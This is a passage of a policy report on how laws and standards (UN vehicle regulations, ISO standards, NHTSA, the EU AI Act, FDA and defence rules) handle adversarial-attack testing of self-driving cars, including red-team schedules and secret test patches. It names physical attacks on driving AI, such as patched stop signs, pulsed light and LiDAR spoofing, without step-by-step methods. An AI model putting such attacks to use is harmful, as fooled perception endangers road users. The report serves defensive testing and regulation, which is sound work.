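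Twelve months is a reasonable maximum interval between red-team exercises if the other tests deal with most new flaws. In the example with 0.5 remaining flaws a year, testing every twelve months costs less than 1% more than testing at the best interval if the red team finds every flaw, and 23% more if it finds half. An exercise every six months is safer for a new car, or as long as each exercise still finds something serious. The exercises should also vary, because an automated test can repeat the same patches for less money.

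Most attack reviews can be short. The reviewer checks whether the car has the kind of sensor that the attack targets, whether an attacker in the threat model could carry it out, and whether the attack suite already contains something similar. FLASH, the pulsed-light attack, would require a new test for any car whose camera merges several exposures, unless the carmaker has already tested pulsed light. A new patch with a slightly higher success rate might only need to be added to the automated attacks. The 90-day limit comes from McAfee, which gave Tesla and Mobileye 90 days' notice before publishing. A carmaker that takes longer than that to test an attack may not have finished when the instructions appear online.

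The schedule should also cover old software versions. If 200,000 customers still drive with last year's software, the review should include their cars, and the testers should keep at least one car that runs it. If a deadline passes without a test, releases of new versions should stop automatically until the test is done, and the person responsible for safety should decide whether the cars already on the road need a restriction in the meantime.

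## What laws and standards require

The carmaker in the running example chose its own attacks, pass marks and deadlines. Laws and standards leave most of these choices to the carmaker. For any rule that applies to its car, it needs to know whether the rule mentions physical or adversarial attacks, requires a test, specifies the attacks, and sets how often the test must be repeated.

### UN Regulation 155 and the patched stop sign

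UN Regulation 155 is the main binding rule on the cybersecurity of road vehicles. In countries that apply it, a new type of car needs official approval under the regulation. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) publishes the consolidated text as *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025).

An annex lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, including spoofed satellite navigation messages, interference with sensors and manipulation of what a sensor measures. Its example of such manipulation is a magnet that misleads a gearbox sensor. The list doesn't mention cameras, LiDAR, altered signs or adversarial examples.

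It is debatable whether a patch on a stop sign counts as a threat. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and the patch touches none of the car's components. But the regulation defines a threat broadly, as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system or a person. The magnet supports this wider reading, because it misleads a sensor without breaking into software. Manufacturers must also consider any relevant risk beyond those listed, and after nine years of published attacks on signs, a manufacturer would struggle to argue that such attacks aren't relevant.

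Before approval, the manufacturer must do "appropriate and sufficient testing" of the security measures it has implemented, so a manufacturer with no measure against patches has nothing to test. The approval authority, or a technical service working for it, must also test a vehicle, but it checks only a sample of the measures, mainly those against risks rated high in the manufacturer's own risk assessment. Under the example values in ISO/SAE 21434, a home-made patch has high feasibility and one that requires stolen weights has low feasibility. If a manufacturer assumes attackers need the weights, the official tests may therefore never include a patch.

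Some of the listed defences are also poorly suited to physical attacks. To prevent spoofing, the car must verify that messages are authentic, which is possible for a digitally signed radio message but not for a painted sign. For manipulated sensor data, the annex suggests comparing several sources, but the frustum attack evades this kind of check. If a listed defence isn't sufficient, the manufacturer has to find another.

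The regulation sets several deadlines, but none for repeating a test. The certificate for the manufacturer's security management is valid for at most three years. The Italian Ministry of Infrastructure and Transport (2022) audits certificate holders at least every twelve months during that time, but these audits concern the manufacturer's processes. At least once a year, the manufacturer must report on new attacks and confirm that its defences still work. It must also notify the authority of any change that affects the car's cybersecurity, and the authority can then demand another test report.

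A manufacturer can't honestly give the yearly confirmation that its patch filter still works if it has only replayed last year's patches. An authority could ask for results with newly optimised patches as evidence, apparently without any change to the regulation.

The manufacturer's duties also continue after production ends, until no vehicle of that type is left on the road. The legal basis for these later duties is less clear. A 2026 document on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, contains a request for guidance on what that basis is and which authority the duties concern.

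### Software updates and self-driving cars

UN Regulation 156 covers software updates. The UK approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, identifies ISO 24089 as the closest standard in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. Before an update, the manufacturer has to assess whether it affects an approved system or the car's safety, and document that the update has passed verification and validation. This is the natural stage to check whether an old adversarial patch can fool a retrained detector again. However, the regulation doesn't require tests with such patches, so a detector that recognises signs without patches as well as before could pass.

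In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the rules are identical under two international agreements. Countries in the first agreement recognise one another's approvals and use the version called UN Regulation 185. Global Technical Regulation 26 is the version under the second agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China and does not provide for mutual recognition.

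UN News (2026) expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but an official of the responsible working party told the news agency AFP he expected January 2027. January is more plausible for Regulation 185, because an amendment to Regulation 155 that the forum adopted in June 2023 took effect the following January. The global technical regulation doesn't bind American carmakers by itself. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, each country has to take the regulation through its national process and can conclude that it can't adopt the rules.

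The new rules require tests but let manufacturers decide much of what those tests contain. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposal as requiring manufacturers to test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, write a safety case, and monitor the cars after release. The session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe the drafts as relying more on safety cases and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass marks. NHTSA lists six groups of provisions in the draft, none of which is specifically about attackers. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a blog post by a vehicle security company, describes the cybersecurity provisions as consistent with Regulations 155 and 156, so the gaps in those regulations probably remain.

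The safety benchmark can also cover patches. According to AUTOCRYPT, a self-driving car has to be at least as safe as a competent human driver and prevent reasonably foreseeable and preventable injuries. A competent driver would take the patch for graffiti and stop. A car that drives on falls short of the benchmark, whether or not the patch counts as a cyberattack. The same argument applies when a laser hides a pedestrian from the car's LiDAR but a human driver could plainly see them.

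Reporting rules could still miss such failures. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to change one kind of reportable incident from a "compromised" safety-relevant control unit to any identified cybersecurity threat to such a unit. An adversarial patch doesn't compromise a control unit, so the original wording wouldn't cover it. Under the proposed wording, whether a patch attack is reportable depends on how broadly the authority interprets "threat".

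The new rules don't cover cars that only assist a driver, which fall under UN Regulation 171. That regulation requires manufacturers to demonstrate their safety management every three years and report annually, according to the same 2026 document, but neither deadline applies to adversarial testing.

### Voluntary standards and American guidance

ISO/SAE 21434 is voluntary, but it closely matches what Regulation 155 requires, so carmakers have a strong reason to follow it. It explains how to analyse threats but doesn't prescribe a set of physical attacks. According to NHTSA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), the standard recommends penetration testing and requires an audit of the organisation's cybersecurity, but neither has to include a test using a road sign with an adversarial patch on it.

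ISO 21448 instead covers hazards from systems that work as designed but aren't good enough, such as a detector that misses faded signs. It requires manufacturers to look for dangerous scenarios, including unknown ones, but excludes cybersecurity threats. An adversarial patch can easily be overlooked under both standards unless someone makes either the safety engineers or the security team responsible for it. The safety engineers may leave it to the security team because an attacker is involved, while the security team may regard a missed sign as a perception problem.

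Two newer standards deal more directly with AI and autonomy. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers safety risks from errors in a vehicle's AI. Its scope includes insufficient outputs and hardware faults but doesn't mention attackers. UL 4600 sets out what the safety case for an autonomous product must address and requires a security plan, but it doesn't set pass marks for road performance or prescribe a fixed list of attacks. Both standards call for manufacturers to keep checking safety during operation, but neither specifies when to repeat a particular attack.

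NHTSA's guidance comes closest to a list of physical attacks on driving AI. In it, the agency asks manufacturers to consider GPS spoofing, modified road signs, jamming and spoofing of LiDAR and radar, camera blinding, and inputs that cause false detections in machine learning systems. As an example of sign modification, NHTSA cites McAfee research that made a Tesla misread a speed limit.

The guidance is voluntary, though, and the list only covers risks to consider. It separately recommends cybersecurity testing, including penetration tests, but doesn't specify that the tests should cover the listed attacks. It recommends qualified testers who weren't part of the development team and have a strong incentive to find weaknesses. It also suggests that companies consider annual cybersecurity audits of their organisation and products, which could uncover missing tests but aren't tests themselves.

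### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the only one of these binding rules that names adversarial examples. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, their security measures must prevent, detect and respond to "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". This wording covers a printed patch as well as a digitally altered image.

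Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before putting them on the market, against metrics and thresholds they have defined in advance. But neither article specifies which adversarial examples to use, how often they may succeed or when to repeat the tests. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, so a major update can trigger new tests.

Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The first group includes systems that identify people in a crowd by their faces, but not a face lock that only checks whether someone is the phone's owner.

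Most of the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 15, don't apply directly to the stop-sign car, because the Act leaves type-approved vehicles to vehicle law. The European Commission has to take these requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components. It could do this by amending its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. Until then, a carmaker can't assume that Article 15 requires it to test for patches, but it can't rule out a later requirement either. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military purposes.

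European standards are supposed to turn Article 15 into practical requirements. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing one on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282. Their work on standards for the Act has run late. The first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment only in October 2025, and the delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. A company that follows a finished standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act, but only after the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. Until then, a draft can help a test team plan but gives no such legal protection.

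### Medical devices and weapons

US law requires makers of connected medical devices to plan how they will find and fix security weaknesses after a device goes on sale. In the 2025 edition of its guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, the regulator, the FDA, recommends several kinds of security testing, including penetration tests, and asks for details of the testers' independence and expertise.

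The guidance also recommends repeating security tests after release at regular intervals that suit the risk, such as once a year. It is unusual in suggesting an interval for tests rather than for audits or reports. However, it doesn't require testing a surgical robot by placing a misleading pattern in front of its camera. A separate January 2025 FDA draft on AI-enabled devices lists evasion among the threats to consider.

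The US Department of Defense has the clearest requirement to test against opponents who adapt. Its Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires realistic testing to show that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons work as intended against adversaries who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. The Marines who hid under a cardboard box to evade detection in a DARPA test would be an example of such adversaries. The directive also requires retesting after a system changes, to check that its safety features still work.

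The department's Manual 5000.101, from 2024, deals specifically with operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Neither document provides a standard set of adversarial patches or a fixed testing interval for all systems, so each programme's test plan sets the details. These rules bind the department's own programmes, and a commercial drone maker may encounter them only through a defence contract.

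### The answers compared

| Rule or standard | Names physical or adversarial attacks? | Requires a test? | Specifies the attacks? | Sets an interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Binding** | | | | |
| UN Regulation 155 | Sensor interference and manipulation, but not adversarial examples | Yes, before approval | Lists threats, not test attacks | Three-year certificate and yearly report, but no test interval |
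| UN Regulation 156 | No attacks on AI models | Verification and validation of updates | No | At each update |
| UN Regulation 185 (probably from January 2027) | Not among the draft's main provisions | Yes: simulation, track and road | No standard set of attacks | Monitoring after release |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, adversarial examples | Yes, before sale | No | No, but a substantial modification requires a new assessment |
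| US Directive 3000.09 (defence programmes) | Adversaries' countermeasures | Yes | No | After changes |
| **Voluntary** | | | | |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | No prescribed set of physical attacks | Recommends penetration tests | No | No fixed test interval |
| ISO 21448 | Excludes cybersecurity threats | Yes, for safety | No | No fixed test interval |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Not in its stated scope | Yes, for AI safety | No | No fixed test interval |
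| UL 4600 | Requires a security plan | Evidence for the safety case | No | No fixed test interval |
| NHTSA guidance | Yes, including modified signs and LiDAR spoofing | Recommends security tests | Lists risks to consider | Suggests yearly audits |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | No physical attacks on AI | Recommends security tests | No | Suggests regular tests, for example yearly |

If a voluntary standard requires a test, a company has to run that test to claim compliance. A contract can also make the standard binding on a supplier.

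None of these laws and standards specifies both which physical attacks to test and a fixed interval for retesting. A carmaker could comply with every rule that applies to it without ever test-driving a car past an adversarial patch.

### Should the law prescribe the attacks?

The best argument for a mandatory list of attacks is that it would make results comparable. Suppose one carmaker tries three old patches and reports no successes in 90 runs. Another optimises new patches against its own model's weights and reports that the most effective one succeeds in 13% of runs. The second carmaker knows far more about its car but looks worse. If both had to test the same attacks and count successes the same way, an authority could compare the cars.

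This matters especially for vehicles because countries recognise one another's approvals. If one authority treats adversarial patches as a cybersecurity threat and another doesn't, a manufacturer can apply to the more lenient one and sell the car in both countries. Siddartha Khastgir, in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), welcomes the new rules partly because uniform requirements and testing help prevent fragmented approaches. The same reasoning supports a list of attacks, though he doesn't call for one.

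A list of attacks also sets a minimum standard. The illustrative test schedule costs $385,000 a year, which a competitor can save by deciding that adversarial patches are not a relevant risk. Customers can't see the difference when they buy. A legal minimum would remove this disadvantage for careful manufacturers, at least for the attacks on the list.

The main objection is that lists go out of date. In April 2023, officials proposed better explanations and examples for the spoofing threats in Regulation 155. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2023), all 35 parties present voted in favour, yet the change took effect only in January 2024, nine months after it was proposed. A list could also be out of date from the start. Researchers had published the stop-sign sticker attack before the UN adopted Regulation 155 in 2020, and the annex still doesn't mention altered signs.

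Supporters of a list can reply that old attacks are still worth testing because updates can make cars vulnerable to them again. They can also put the list in a document that is easier to change than the regulation. Regulation 155 already has a mechanism for this. When authorities disagree about how to assess cars, a UN working party has to agree on a common interpretation that all of them must follow. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes separate guidance meant to harmonise how manufacturers and authorities apply the automated driving rules. The officials responsible have also asked for a mandate to keep developing amendments to both versions of those rules.

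The second, more serious objection is that developers train to the test. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect the official emissions test and pollute less during it. If the list of patches were published, a carmaker could retrain on it in good faith and improve its test results without making the car much safer. Attackers could also read the list and choose something that isn't on it.

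Authorities can reduce this problem by publishing the types of attack but keeping the actual patterns secret. Suppose an authority has 100 secret patches and draws 10 at random for each approval. A car is vulnerable to 20 of the 100, and each patch either always works on it or never does. The probability that the car passes is

$$\frac{\binom{80}{10}}{\binom{100}{10}} \approx 9.5\%$$

The authority would therefore catch this car about 90% of the time. If a car were vulnerable to only five of the patches, the authority would catch it about 42% of the time. With a published list of ten patches, the authority would catch neither car if the manufacturers had trained their detectors to resist all ten.

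The patches don't stay secret, because each test shows the manufacturer some of them. If manufacturers share what they see, they will have seen roughly 65 of the 100 patches after ten approvals. The authority therefore has to keep making new ones, which requires money and skilled staff. Testing with randomly drawn patches also doesn't replace an adaptive attack on the car's own defences.

Another option is to require a car to withstand any attack up to a certain effort score, and leave independent testers to find the strongest one. Certifiers of fingerprint readers already combine effort levels with a standard way of counting errors. Such a rule would go out of date more slowly than a list of patches. But two laboratories may find attacks of very different quality, so the rule would also need a few reference attacks to check the testers' skill.

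The case for prescribing how often to test is stronger than the case for prescribing which attacks to use. Developers can train a detector to resist the attacks a rule names, and the list goes out of date when somebody invents a new one. A maximum interval, such as twelve months, has neither problem. A rule can also require tests after major changes, as the payment card standard does, which answers the usual objection that one interval can't suit both a robotaxi with weekly updates and a car whose software hardly changes.

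On balance, regulators should require a short list of attack types, a common definition of success, some secret patterns and a maximum interval between tests. They should treat a pass as a minimum and also require manufacturers to search for other attacks themselves. The FIA, the international motoring federation, takes a similar view of the new UN rules as a whole. Its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* calls them the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.
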